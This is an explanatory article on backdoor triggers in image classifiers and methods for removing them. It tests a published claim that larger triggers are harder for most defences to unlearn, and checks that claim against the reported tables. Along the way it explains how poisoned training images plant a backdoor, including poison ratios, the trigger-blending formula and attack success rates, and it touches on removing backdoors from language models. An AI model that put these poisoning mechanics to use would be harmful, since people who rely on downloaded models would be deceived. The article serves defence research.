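# Trigger size and backdoor removal: whether larger triggers are harder to unlearn, and why

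## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean to remove a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an answer that an attacker chose. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". The trigger can be as simple as a small white square in one corner of the picture.

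Many people who use neural networks download a trained model or pay someone else to train one, and they can check only how it does on ordinary pictures. A user who discovers a backdoor may have no replacement model, so researchers have developed methods that remove the hidden rule and leave the rest of the model working. It is an open question whether trigger size affects how well these methods work. In *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022) claimed that as triggers grew, most defences tended to do worse, while their own method, BaEraser, tended to do better.

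### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, holds 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Suppose an attacker picks 2,500 of the training images (5%), paints a white 3x3 square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes all their labels to "aeroplane". Training then runs as usual, comparing the network's answers with the labels, batch by batch, and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. From the 47,500 untouched images, the network learns what the ten kinds of object look like. The poisoned images show frogs, ships and dogs, all labelled "aeroplane", and have only the square in common. The easiest way for the network to match their labels is to learn that the square means "aeroplane", whatever else is in the picture.

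Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this attack in *BadNets*. They began with handwritten digits and a trigger of one bright pixel. On clean images, the backdoored network's error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor. On triggered images, it failed to output the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. A buyer who tests such a network only on clean images will see nothing wrong. In a second experiment, with American traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the network classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network made the same mistake when the researchers put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office. In a network with this kind of backdoor, they also found groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

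The number of poisoned images matters too. The digit attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, tested ratios from 10% down to 0.1%, which is 50 images on CIFAR-10. With no defence, a higher ratio usually made the backdoor more reliable.

### Size, transparency, pattern and position

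A short formula describes how the attacker adds the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give it in this form:

x' = (1 - m) * x + m * p

Here x is the original image, x' is the triggered one, p is the pattern (a colour for every pixel) and m is the mask (a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel). The multiplication works pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between mix the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100, the pattern there is white (255) and the mask value is 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, a lightening that a viewer could easily miss.

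Trigger size is the number of pixels where the mask m is above 0. Transparency depends on how far m is below 1 at those pixels. The pattern p can be plain white, a checkerboard, random colours or a piece of text, and its position can be fixed or vary from image to image. An attacker can change each of these properties independently.

Papers usually give the size as the side of a square, which hides how small most of these triggers are.

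| Trigger | Pixels covered | Share of a 32x32 image |
|---|---|---|
| 3x3 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 5x5 | 25 | 2.4% |
| 7x7 | 49 | 4.8% |
| 16x16 | 256 | 25% |

Enlarging a trigger from 3x3 to 7x7 pixels multiplies its area by more than five but still leaves over 95% of a 32x32 image unchanged. The share it covers also depends on the size of the image. A 7x7 trigger covers 6.3% of a 28x28 handwritten digit but about 0.1% of a 224x224 photograph.

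A trigger's size is easy to confuse with its transparency. Wang and colleagues measure a trigger by its mask's L1 norm, the sum of all the values in the mask. An opaque 3x3 square has a norm of 9, and so does a 6x6 square with m = 0.25 throughout, though it covers four times the area. For the all-or-nothing masks of the simplest attacks, the norm equals the area in pixels. The two differ for blended triggers, which spread a faint pattern over the entire image, so the area is 100% but m is small everywhere.

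Trigger size and transparency also affect an attack's success differently. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied them separately on CIFAR-10 in *TrojanZoo*. When they enlarged a faint trigger from 2x2 to 5x5, the success of most attacks rose by less than 10%. When they kept the trigger at 3x3 and made it more transparent, most attacks weakened sharply once transparency passed 0.6. The BadNets attack with a 3x3 trigger succeeded 72.4% of the time at a transparency of 0.8, compared with 94.5% in a separate test with an opaque trigger. These results are about planting a backdoor rather than removing it, but they show why an experiment on trigger size has to keep transparency constant.

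*TrojanZoo* defines its mask the opposite way from the formula above, so 1 means "keep the original pixel". Its equation also uses the transparency value as the weight of the pattern. The experiments cannot have used that weighting, because a value of 0 would then delete the trigger, and the attacks work well at 0.

### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and accuracy cost

Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, counting only images that do not belong there already:

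ASR = (triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target) / (all triggered images from other classes)

In the running example, the tester leaves out the 1,000 aeroplanes in the test set, adds the white square to the other 9,000 images and counts how many the model labels "aeroplane". If the aeroplanes were included, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% just by recognising them. Even without them, such a model will rarely score zero, because it sometimes mistakes a bird for an aeroplane.

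A low ASR does not guarantee correct answers. If the target class is not "dog", a repaired model that labels every triggered cat "dog" has an ASR of 0% but is always wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label. On CIFAR-10, the two figures added up to nearly 100% for most pairs of attack and defence, so triggered images that were no longer classified as the target class mostly got their true label. On datasets with 100 or 200 classes, the sum was often well below 100%.

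Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The accuracy loss from a removal method is clean accuracy before removal minus clean accuracy after it, in percentage points. It excludes accuracy the model lost when the attacker planted the backdoor, and it can be negative. In one of the face-recognition models that Wang and colleagues repaired, clean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.2%, an accuracy loss of -8.4 points, because the attack had damaged the model and the repair included some useful extra training.

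### How defenders remove a backdoor

The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which the defender briefly trains the model further on a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the method relies on the backdoor fading as the weights change. Results vary widely. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four BadNets models for a single pass over their clean data, and ASR stayed above 93% in all of them. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) ran ten passes over 5% of the training data, with a high initial learning rate and random cropping, flipping and masking of the images. This reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 17%. They suspect that the cropping helped, because it adds black borders that may resemble the black-and-white trigger.

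Fine-pruning relies on the observation that some neurons fire only for the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) run clean images through the network, record the average activity of each neuron in a late layer, and delete neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy starts to fall. They then fine-tune the remaining network. Deletion alone cut ASR from 99% to 0% on a face-recognition model and from 77% to 13% on a speech model. They added fine-tuning because an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the same neurons that handle clean images.

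Li and colleagues propose neural attention distillation (NAD), which uses two copies of the model. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean data and freezes it as a "teacher". The other copy, still backdoored, then trains on the same data with an extra penalty whenever its attention maps differ from the teacher's. An attention map shows how strongly a layer responds at each place in the image, so the training adjusts the backdoored copy's internal responses to match the teacher's, as well as adjusting its final answers.

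All of these are forms of blind removal, in which the defender has clean data but does not know what the trigger looks like. Li and colleagues compared them on the same BadNets model for CIFAR-10.

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 85.65% | |
| Fine-tuning | 17.18% | 81.22% | 4.43 points |
| Fine-pruning | 99.73% | 81.14% | 4.51 points |
| NAD | 4.77% | 81.17% | 4.48 points |

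The drops in accuracy are within a tenth of a point of one another, while ASR ranges from under 5% to almost 100%. A defender who looked only at clean accuracy could not tell the successful repair from the failed one. Li and colleagues think fine-pruning failed because their network was small, with so few neurons in its last convolutional layer that clean and backdoor behaviour depended on the same ones.

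Unlearning with a trigger is more direct. A defender who knows the trigger adds it to clean images, keeps the true labels, and trains the model on them until it stops classifying images with the square as "aeroplane". A defender who does not know the trigger must first reconstruct it from the model, a step called trigger recovery. For each class, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest mask and pattern that make the model assign images from every other class to that class. If one class needs an unusually small mask, it is probably the attacker's target, and the mask and pattern approximate the trigger.

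They then fine-tuned the model for one pass over a sample of the training data, with the recovered trigger added to a fifth of the images. On a model that classifies German traffic signs, this reduced ASR from 97.40% to 0.14% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Using the attacker's real trigger instead reduced ASR to 0.19%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left ASR at 95.69%, so nearly all of the reduction in this experiment came from including the trigger in the training images. BaEraser also recovers a trigger first, but then trains the model away from the attacker's label instead of towards the true one.

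The word "unlearning" is also used more broadly. The survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) applies it to Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, a defence that makes a model unlearn a few clean images so that the defender can identify the backdoor neurons and prune them.

### Two meanings of complete removal

In most papers on backdoor defence, removing a backdoor means that its trigger no longer works. The measure is the attack success rate (ASR), and complete removal lowers it to about the level of a model without a backdoor.

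Research on machine unlearning uses a stricter standard, which comes from privacy law and the right to have one's data erased. *Delta-Influence* (2024) says the unlearned model should ideally be equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the data in question. In the CIFAR-10 example, that is a network trained on only the 47,500 clean images.

A model can meet the first standard without meeting the second. After its repair, the face-recognition model had an ASR of only 3.7%, but its clean accuracy had risen to 79.2%, above the original model's 77.2% before the attack. The repair had therefore disabled the trigger without restoring the original model. A low ASR also applies only to the trigger tested. Part of the backdoor may survive in the weights, and a slightly different trigger or further training could reactivate it.

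Retraining works only as well as the defender has identified the poisoned images. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining puts the backdoor back if some poisoned images remain in the training set. A defender who found 1,000 of the 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and retrained on the remaining 49,000 would still be using a training set that is 3% poisoned. *MUBox* (2025), a test suite for unlearning methods, assumes an easier case, in which the model's owner has identified the poisoned data and wants to restore the original performance without retraining. Even then, the methods' success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack.

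Someone who has only downloaded a model has no training set to clean, so they cannot retrain the model on clean data and compare the repaired model with the retrained one, as the stricter standard requires. ASR is easier to measure if the tester has the trigger. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves always have it, but a real defender may have only a reconstruction.

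## How does unlearning erase a backdoor, and what was claimed about trigger size?

BaEraser, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2022, first recovers the trigger and then trains the model away from the attacker's label. Their explanation for the claim about trigger size depends on how the second step works.

The defender has the backdoored model and a small set of clean, labelled images, but does not know the trigger, the target class or which training images the attacker poisoned. With only 500 clean images, BaEraser lowered ASR by up to 98%.

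### Recovering the trigger

A backdoored model usually responds to many patterns besides the attacker's trigger. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a 3x3 trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and reconstructed it repeatedly from different random starting points. The reconstructions formed a continuous range, and many worked better than the original. A model with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to some patterns in between. A defender who reconstructs and unlearns only one pattern may therefore leave the attacker's trigger working.

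Their solution, which BaEraser adopts, is the max-entropy staircase approximator. It trains several generators, small neural networks that each turn random numbers into a candidate trigger. Each generator has its own confidence threshold, and its training minimises this loss, averaged over a batch of clean images:

L_R = max(0, ε - F(x + G(δ))[y]) - η H(G(δ); δ')

Here δ is random noise, G(δ) is the pattern the generator makes from it, F(x + G(δ))[y] is the probability the model gives to class y when image x carries that pattern, and ε is the threshold. Suppose ε is 0.8 and a pattern raises the probability of "aeroplane" to only 0.3. The first part of the loss is then 0.5, and training adjusts the generator to make stronger patterns. Once the probability reaches 0.8, the first part is zero, and a stronger pattern doesn't reduce it further.

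The second part rewards variety. H estimates how much information the patterns carry about the noise that produced them (δ' is a second, independent noise sample used in the estimate). A generator always turns the same noise into the same pattern, so this quantity equals the entropy of the patterns, a measure of how widely they spread. The coefficient η sets the weight of this part. Qiao and colleagues tried three values of η at a threshold of 0.8. At 0, the generator produced only a few distinct patterns. At 0.1, the patterns were both varied and effective. At 10, they spread so widely that many did not work.

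The word "staircase" refers to the thresholds. Every pattern that reaches a probability of 0.9 also reaches 0.8 and 0.5, so the set for each threshold contains the sets for higher ones. If each generator covers one of these sets evenly, stacking the sets gives a stepped approximation of how strongly the model responds to every possible pattern.

Because the target class is unknown, BaEraser repeats the search for every class. It then adds the candidates to clean images, measures their ASR and discards those below a chosen level, which should eliminate the candidates for classes without a backdoor. When Qiao and colleagues searched all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the recovered patterns had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target and below 5.8% for the others. According to Liu and colleagues, the check also removes adversarial noise, which can make a model misclassify one image but has little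 effect on others.

Qiao and colleagues tested their method on 51 black-and-white 3x3 triggers, which represent all 512 possible patterns if rotations, reflections and colour inversions are treated as the same. They unlearned the recovered triggers by training the model on images that carried them, with the true labels. Unlearning a single reconstructed trigger left an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.4% to 51.4%, depending on the trigger and the run. With their best generator, the ASR never exceeded 5.9% and averaged 3.4%, close to the 2.4% they got with the attacker's real trigger.

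All of those triggers were 3x3, and the method assumed that the defender knew the approximate size. The generator had 27 outputs, three colour values for each of nine pixels, whereas a 7x7 trigger would need 147. Liu and colleagues tested BaEraser on 3x3, 5x5 and 7x7 triggers, but they do not list trigger size among its inputs, even though a generator must produce patterns of a definite size.

### Running training in reverse

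Ordinary training measures the error on an image with the cross-entropy loss, -log(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. Suppose a picture of a frog contains the trigger and is labelled "aeroplane". If the network gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and to 4.6 at 0.01. Training uses gradient descent to adjust the weights so that this loss falls, while gradient ascent adjusts them so that it rises.

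The simplest version of BaEraser's second stage minimises

L_U = -CE(F(x_b), y_b)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, x_b is an image with a recovered trigger and y_b is the attacker's target class. The minus sign means that minimising L_U raises the loss, so the model becomes less likely to label a triggered frog "aeroplane".

Liu and colleagues found that this alone caused catastrophic forgetting, in which further training destroys abilities that the defender wanted to keep. Part of the problem is that cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so ascent has no natural stopping point, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don’t Shift the Trigger*. Even if the model never classifies a triggered frog as an aeroplane, ascent can still increase the loss by lowering the probability of the aeroplane label from one in a thousand to one in a million.

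The steps also grow as the backdoor weakens. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, give the gradient with respect to the network's scores, which the network converts into probabilities. By their formula, ascent lowers the target class's score in proportion to 1 - p, where p is the probability of that class. This factor is 0.01 when the backdoor is intact and p is 0.99, and it rises to 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01. In ordinary training, by contrast, the steps shrink as the answers improve.

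These growing steps change weights that the network also uses for clean images. The simple loss has no term for real aeroplanes, so training can reduce it by making the network less likely to predict "aeroplane" for any image.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, observed the resulting instability in CLIP, a large model that matches images with text. One or two passes of gradient ascent over images with the real trigger removed the backdoor about as well as their own method, but further passes often sharply reduced clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with BaEraser, where the last reductions in ASR lowered clean accuracy more than the first ones.

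### The full loss

To limit the damage, BaEraser adds two terms to the loss:

L_U = α [CE(F(x_c), y_c) - CE(F(x_b), y_b)] + β Σ_k w_k |θ_k - θ_0,k|

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images x_c with their true labels y_c. Minimising it keeps the model accurate on clean images. The second is the ascent term from before, with its minus sign. The third is a weighted L1 penalty for changing the model's weights. For each weight k, it takes the absolute difference between the current value θ_k and the value θ_0,k in the backdoored model, multiplies this by an importance w_k, and adds up the results. The coefficients α and β set the balance between the first two terms and the penalty.

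The importance of a weight comes from the clean images:

w_k = (1/N) |∂CE(F(x_c), y_c) / ∂θ_k|

The fraction inside the bars is the gradient, which measures how much the loss on clean images would change if weight k moved slightly, and N is the number of clean images. Suppose one weight has an importance of 0.5 and another 0.01. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty, before multiplication by β, while moving the second by 0.1 adds 0.001. The penalty is fifty times as large for the first weight, so unlearning can change the second much more freely.

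BaEraser recalculates these importances at every step, which is why Liu and colleagues call the penalty dynamic. At the start, the model does well on clean images, so the gradients are usually small and the penalty is weak. If unlearning starts to lower clean accuracy, the gradients grow and the penalty strengthens.

Liu and colleagues tested the penalty by varying the ratio β/α. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 for BadNets and for TrojanNN, an attack that uses a specially crafted trigger to add a backdoor to an already trained model.

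| β/α | BadNets ASR | BadNets clean accuracy | TrojanNN ASR | TrojanNN clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 98.80% | 83.81% | 99.74% | 84.15% |
| 0.001 | 2.20% | 77.76% | 4.36% | 62.81% |
| 1 | 7.88% | 79.09% | 9.45% | 71.25% |
| 100 | 9.99% | 80.47% | 30.39% | 75.63% |

With a ratio of 0.001, the penalty has almost no influence, but the clean-image term is still active. Removing the TrojanNN backdoor then lowered clean accuracy by 21 points, so also training on clean images was not enough to preserve that accuracy. At a ratio of 100, clean accuracy dropped by only 8.5 points, but ASR was seven times higher. The penalty preserves clean accuracy partly by leaving more of the backdoor in place.

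BaEraser reduced accuracy more in an outside test. Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, ran it on a CIFAR-10 model whose backdoor made it label images "bird". They supplied the real trigger, so errors in trigger recovery could not affect the result. With 500 images for unlearning, ASR fell from 94.5% to 3.8%, but clean accuracy fell 11 points, from 70.5% to 59.5%. Liu and colleagues' drop for BadNets at a ratio of 1 was under 5 points. Accuracy fell most on real birds. The repaired model recognised 33% of them, compared with 61% for a model retrained without the poisoned images. With 5,000 images, clean accuracy was even lower, at 42%, and the model recognised only 15% of birds.

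Liu and colleagues had given an example of the opposite outcome, using an image whose true class was the attacker's target. The model still classified the image correctly after BaEraser, and they credited the penalty for this. The bird figures suggest that the penalty does not reliably protect the target class as a whole.

### The claim about trigger size

Liu and colleagues compared BaEraser with three other defences at three trigger sizes. As triggers grew, BaEraser tended to improve while the others tended to get worse, and Liu and colleagues offered an explanation for this difference.

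1. A larger trigger forms a more distinct feature, one that the network can more easily tell apart from the normal content of an image.
2. It also affects more neurons, and affects them more deeply.
3. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons, therefore has more of them to clean up.
4. Fine-tuning and neural attention distillation (NAD) have to overwrite deeper "memories" in the affected neurons.
5. Gradient ascent, by contrast, converges faster when the pattern is more distinct.
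6. Because it converges faster and in the right direction, it does less damage to normal performance and incurs less of the penalty.

The loss plausibly explains the last two steps. If the trigger activates neurons that clean images hardly use, the weights connected to those neurons have low importance w_k. Gradient ascent can then change these weights a lot with little penalty, and the changes barely affect clean images.

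Liu and colleagues measured the outcome of this process but not its intermediate steps. They reported ASR and clean accuracy for each combination of dataset, attack, trigger size and defence, averaged over five trials.

| Step in the explanation | What would test it | What Liu and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|
| Larger triggers form more distinct features | Internal responses to triggered and clean images, compared by trigger size | ASR before removal, about 98% or more at every size |
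| They affect more neurons, more deeply | The number of neurons affected and the strength of their response, by size | No measurement |
| Pruning must remove more neurons | The number of neurons to delete before the backdoor fails, by size | Only ASR and clean accuracy after pruning |
| Fine-tuning and NAD face deeper memories | How far the weights or activations must change, by size | Only ASR and clean accuracy afterwards |
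| Ascent converges faster | The number of steps needed to reach a given ASR, by size | Progress over the steps, by attack and dataset but not by size |
| Ascent does less damage | Clean accuracy and the value of the penalty, by size | Clean accuracy by size, but not the penalty |

The ASR before removal gives little support to the first step. If triggers of all three sizes activate the backdoor almost every time, ASR cannot show whether the network represents a 7x7 trigger more distinctly than a 3x3 one. The penalty tests do not help either. Their starting figures match those of the 3x3 models, so they show the penalty's effect at only one size.

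The explanation also does not easily fit one of the defences in the comparison. The method that Liu and colleagues label "Fine-Tuning" is Qiao and colleagues' defence, not blind fine-tuning, which uses only clean images. Like BaEraser, it recovers triggers with the staircase method and trains on images that contain them. It gives those images their true labels. If a more distinct pattern gives gradient ascent a clearer direction, it should also help a network learn to classify a frog with the pattern as a frog. Liu and colleagues do not explain why the same property would help one method and hinder the other.

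The second step creates a similar difficulty. If a larger trigger affects more neurons, gradient ascent has more weights to change, just as pruning has more neurons to delete. Some of those neurons may also matter for clean images, and changing them would raise the penalty. A larger trigger would help BaEraser only if its effect were both stronger and well separated from normal features. Counting the affected neurons would not establish this, because the count does not measure how many of them also matter for clean images.

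Liu and colleagues cite the full loss to support the claim of faster convergence, but the loss contains no term for trigger size or distinctness. Any effect must come through the gradients, and it could either speed up or slow convergence. A larger trigger might make the model more confident in the attacker's label, which, by the formula for the scores, would make the first steps of ascent smaller. But the gradient for a weight also depends on the activation of the neuron feeding into it, so a trigger that excites neurons more strongly could produce larger changes. Only an experiment that counts steps at each trigger size could show which effect dominates.

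Faster convergence would not necessarily mean less damage, either. The algorithm, as Liu and colleagues describe it, runs for a fixed number of steps and never checks whether the backdoor has stopped working. If a larger trigger needed four steps and a smaller one needed seven, a run of eight steps would continue for four steps after removing the larger trigger's backdoor, but only one after removing the smaller trigger's. The ascent term is strongest during these extra steps. The penalty and the clean-image term might prevent any harm, but the benefit of faster convergence would then depend on how well they work.

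### Later changes to gradient ascent

*Get Rid Of Your Trail* (2023) extended the same approach, including BaEraser's basic loss, to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A participant whose data an attacker has compromised performs the gradient ascent. That participant's clean images help preserve normal performance, and a penalty limits how far the weights move from those of the shared model.

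Robust Gradient Ascent, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses a "dynamic penalty" to weaken the ascent term so that the loss on triggered examples does not keep growing without limit. Two other terms preserve performance on clean data and keep the model close to a clean base model. BaEraser also has a "dynamic penalty", but it restrains the weights that matter for clean images, while α stays fixed and the ascent term stays at full strength.

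They mainly wanted to prevent trigger shifting, where the trigger stops producing the attacker's label but starts producing another wrong one. Gradient ascent can cause this because it specifies only which answer to avoid. They prove that in a two-class classifier, pushing the model away from one class is equivalent to training it towards the other. They tested the method on text classifiers, including one based on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, so their results do not directly show how it would perform on the image models in BaEraser's experiments.

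Other researchers have replaced gradient ascent altogether. Abdelraheem and colleagues first train the backdoored model further on triggered images with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. The resulting change in the weights gives them an estimate of the direction in which the backdoor lies. They then subtract a multiple of this change from the original backdoored model:

θ_clean = θ_b - α (θ_b+t - θ_b)

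Here θ_b are the weights of the backdoored model, θ_b+t are the weights after the extra training, and α sets how much to subtract. The defender chooses α by checking the results on a small validation set. Because the direction is fixed, the weights cannot drift as they can in gradient ascent.

Subtraction's advantage over gradient ascent was clearest when the defender had to reconstruct the trigger. In one attack on CLIP, the trigger was faint noise across the whole image. Gradient ascent cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.67% to 0.01% with the real trigger, but left it at 76.40% with a reconstructed one. Subtraction with the reconstructed trigger reduced it to 0.90%. For a small patch on the same model, reconstruction made almost no difference to gradient ascent, which left ASR at 7.95% with the real trigger and 8.30% with the reconstructed one. On a larger version of CLIP, however,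 ASR for the patch after gradient ascent was 0% with the real trigger and 49.32% with the reconstructed one. A method that works well with the real trigger can therefore fail when the defender has to reconstruct it.

In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also argue for abandoning gradient ascent, but they address machine unlearning in general. They describe ascent as prone to catastrophic collapse and propose extrapolating between models instead.

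Chapagain and colleagues train the model to ignore the trigger. They insert the trigger into a copy of a clean text. One loss term penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the two texts, and another penalises any difference between its internal representations. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, these terms have a lower limit of zero, which they reach when the trigger changes nothing. The method also trains on clean examples and penalises changes to the weights, as BaEraser does.

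They compared it with the strongest of several rival methods, usually Robust Gradient Ascent, in 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. It did best in 30 by their main measure, which compares accuracy on triggered texts with that of a retrained model. The penalty on weight changes was the most important added term. In one test with the language model Qwen2, removing this penalty raised the share of triggered texts assigned to the attacker's class from 9% to 41%. Their triggers were rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure. These differ in kind as well as in length, so the results cannot show whether longer triggers are easier to unlearn.

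## Do the published figures show that larger triggers are harder or costlier to remove?

Liu and colleagues' figures do not show that the three rival defences do worse against larger triggers. With larger triggers, the ASR remaining after these defences rose in some tests and fell in others, and for two of the three it fell slightly on average. BaEraser did better against larger triggers on CIFAR-10 and in most tests on CIFAR-100, but slightly worse on simpler images.

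### The experiment

Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image network. The four datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes. The attacks were BadNets, TrojanNN and IMC. Like TrojanNN, IMC adds a backdoor to an already trained model, using techniques from adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to fool a network. Each attack used triggers of 3x3, 5x5 and 7x7 pixels, which makes 36 combinations of dataset, attack and size.

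Liu and colleagues ran four defences on each combination: fine-pruning, neural attention distillation (NAD), BaEraser, and a method they call fine-tuning, which trains on recovered triggers with the true labels. Each defence could use 5% of the clean data, drawn from the test set, and they ran the attacks and rival defences with the settings their creators recommended. Every figure is the mean of five trials, but they do not report how much the trials differed. They also do not state the poisoning ratio or the transparency of the triggers, so readers cannot confirm that these stayed constant as trigger size changed.

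The tables are a better guide than the text. Liu and colleagues write in the abstract that BaEraser lowers ASR by 99% on average, and in the introduction they write 98%. But their tables show an average drop of 95 percentage points across the four datasets, from 99.5% to 4.5%.

### ASR after removal

With BadNets on MNIST, fine-pruning left an ASR of 11.53% for the 3x3 trigger and 13.98% for the 7x7 trigger, a rise of 2.45 points. Four datasets and three attacks give 12 such comparisons. The table shows the average remaining ASR across all 12 and the number in which ASR was higher for the largest trigger than for the smallest.

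| Defence | Mean ASR, 3x3 | Mean ASR, 5x5 | Mean ASR, 7x7 | Pairs where ASR rose, 3x3 to 7x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 52.8% | 51.4% | 51.8% | 6 of 12 |
| NAD | 15.9% | 15.7% | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Fine-tuning | 45.4% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| BaEraser | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 6 of 12 |

If trigger size made no difference, ASR would be as likely to rise as to fall in each pair, and at least eight of the 12 pairs would show a rise about 19% of the time. Eight rises are therefore weak evidence of an effect. At least ten would be needed to bring the probability of a chance result below 5%. Some of the rises are also tiny, such as one of fine-tuning's eight, from 53.22% to 53.24%.

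Across the three rival defences combined, 22 of the 36 results are rises. If the results were independent, chance alone would produce at least that many 12% of the time. They are probably not independent, because the tables give a single starting ASR and accuracy for all four defences in each combination, which suggests that the defences started from the same backdoored models. A model whose backdoor was unusually hard to remove would then make all of the defences look worse.

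If trigger size has a steady effect, the 5x5 results should fall between those for the other two sizes. If the order were random, ASR would rise at both steps one time in six, or in about two of the 12 pairs. Fine-pruning's ASR rose at both steps in one pair, fine-tuning's in three and NAD's in five. Among the rival methods, NAD shows the best sign of the predicted effect, although in one of its five pairs the total rise was only 0.29 points. But BaEraser's ASR also rose at both steps in five pairs, and it fell at both steps in only three.

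The claim was also that BaEraser improved as the others got worse. BaEraser improved and all three rivals got worse in just three of the 12 pairs: BadNets on Fashion-MNIST, BadNets on CIFAR-10, and IMC on CIFAR-10. In the Fashion-MNIST case, BaEraser improved by 0.06 points.

### Different datasets, different directions

The results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. This table gives the mean change in ASR, in percentage points, when the trigger grew from 3x3 to 7x7.

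| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | +2.0 | -1.5 | +2.2 | -6.4 |
| NAD | +0.6 | +0.4 | +2.7 | -5.3 |
| Fine-tuning | +1.7 | +1.1 | +4.0 | -5.7 |
| BaEraser | +0.6 | +0.4 | -2.5 | -1.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the averages match the claim, most clearly for IMC. As IMC's trigger grew, the remaining ASR rose from 42.77% to 51.22% after NAD, from 63.67% to 74.85% after fine-tuning and from 65.87% to 72.46% after fine-pruning. After BaEraser, it fell from 12.55% to 8.81%. For all four defences, the ASR for the 5x5 trigger lies between those for the other two sizes.

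TrojanNN on the same dataset does not fit this pattern. ASR fell for every defence between 3x3 and 7x7, though NAD's rose from 29.39% at 3x3 to 38.76% at 5x5 before falling to 24.35% at 7x7. Someone who had tested only 3x3 and 5x5 would have concluded that larger triggers are much harder for NAD to remove.

On CIFAR-100, the trend for the rival defences reverses. Fine-pruning and fine-tuning both left a lower ASR with the 7x7 trigger for all three attacks. For TrojanNN, the ASR after fine-pruning fell from 71.29% to 56.62%. For IMC, the ASR after fine-tuning fell by 12.8 points, whereas on CIFAR-10 it rose by 11.2 points. The proposed explanation, that larger triggers affect more neurons more deeply, does not explain why the effect would reverse on a dataset with 100 labels instead of ten.

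BaEraser improved on CIFAR-100 with TrojanNN and IMC, but so did all the other methods, and BaEraser improved by less in five of the six comparisons with them. With BadNets, it got slightly worse, from 2.20% to 3.81%.

On MNIST, ASR rose for all four defences with all three attacks. BaEraser's ASR rose from 0.23% to 1.08% with BadNets, from 1.21% to 1.85% with TrojanNN, and from 0.55% to 0.90% with IMC. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose in two of three pairs. The direction of these results contradicts the claim, but they are weak evidence because BaEraser had already removed almost all of the backdoor at 3x3, leaving little room for improvement, and none of the rises reached one percentage point.

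### Accuracy cost

Removing a larger trigger might also damage the model more. The table gives the average drop in accuracy over the same 12 pairs.

| Defence | Mean accuracy cost, 3x3 | Mean accuracy cost, 7x7 | Pairs where cost rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 6.4 points | 6.6 points | 5 of 12 |
| NAD | 10.2 points | 10.0 points | 5 of 12 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.9 points | 6.9 points | 5 of 12 |
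| BaEraser | 4.6 points | 4.1 points | 4 of 12 |

For every defence, the cost rose in fewer than half the pairs. Fine-pruning's average cost rose slightly, but it would have fallen without one pair, BadNets on CIFAR-100, where the cost went from 6.28 to 11.60 points.

BaEraser's accuracy loss fell in eight pairs, which is as likely by chance as the eight rises in ASR for NAD and fine-tuning. But the falls cluster on CIFAR-10, where both its ASR and its accuracy loss fell for all three attacks.

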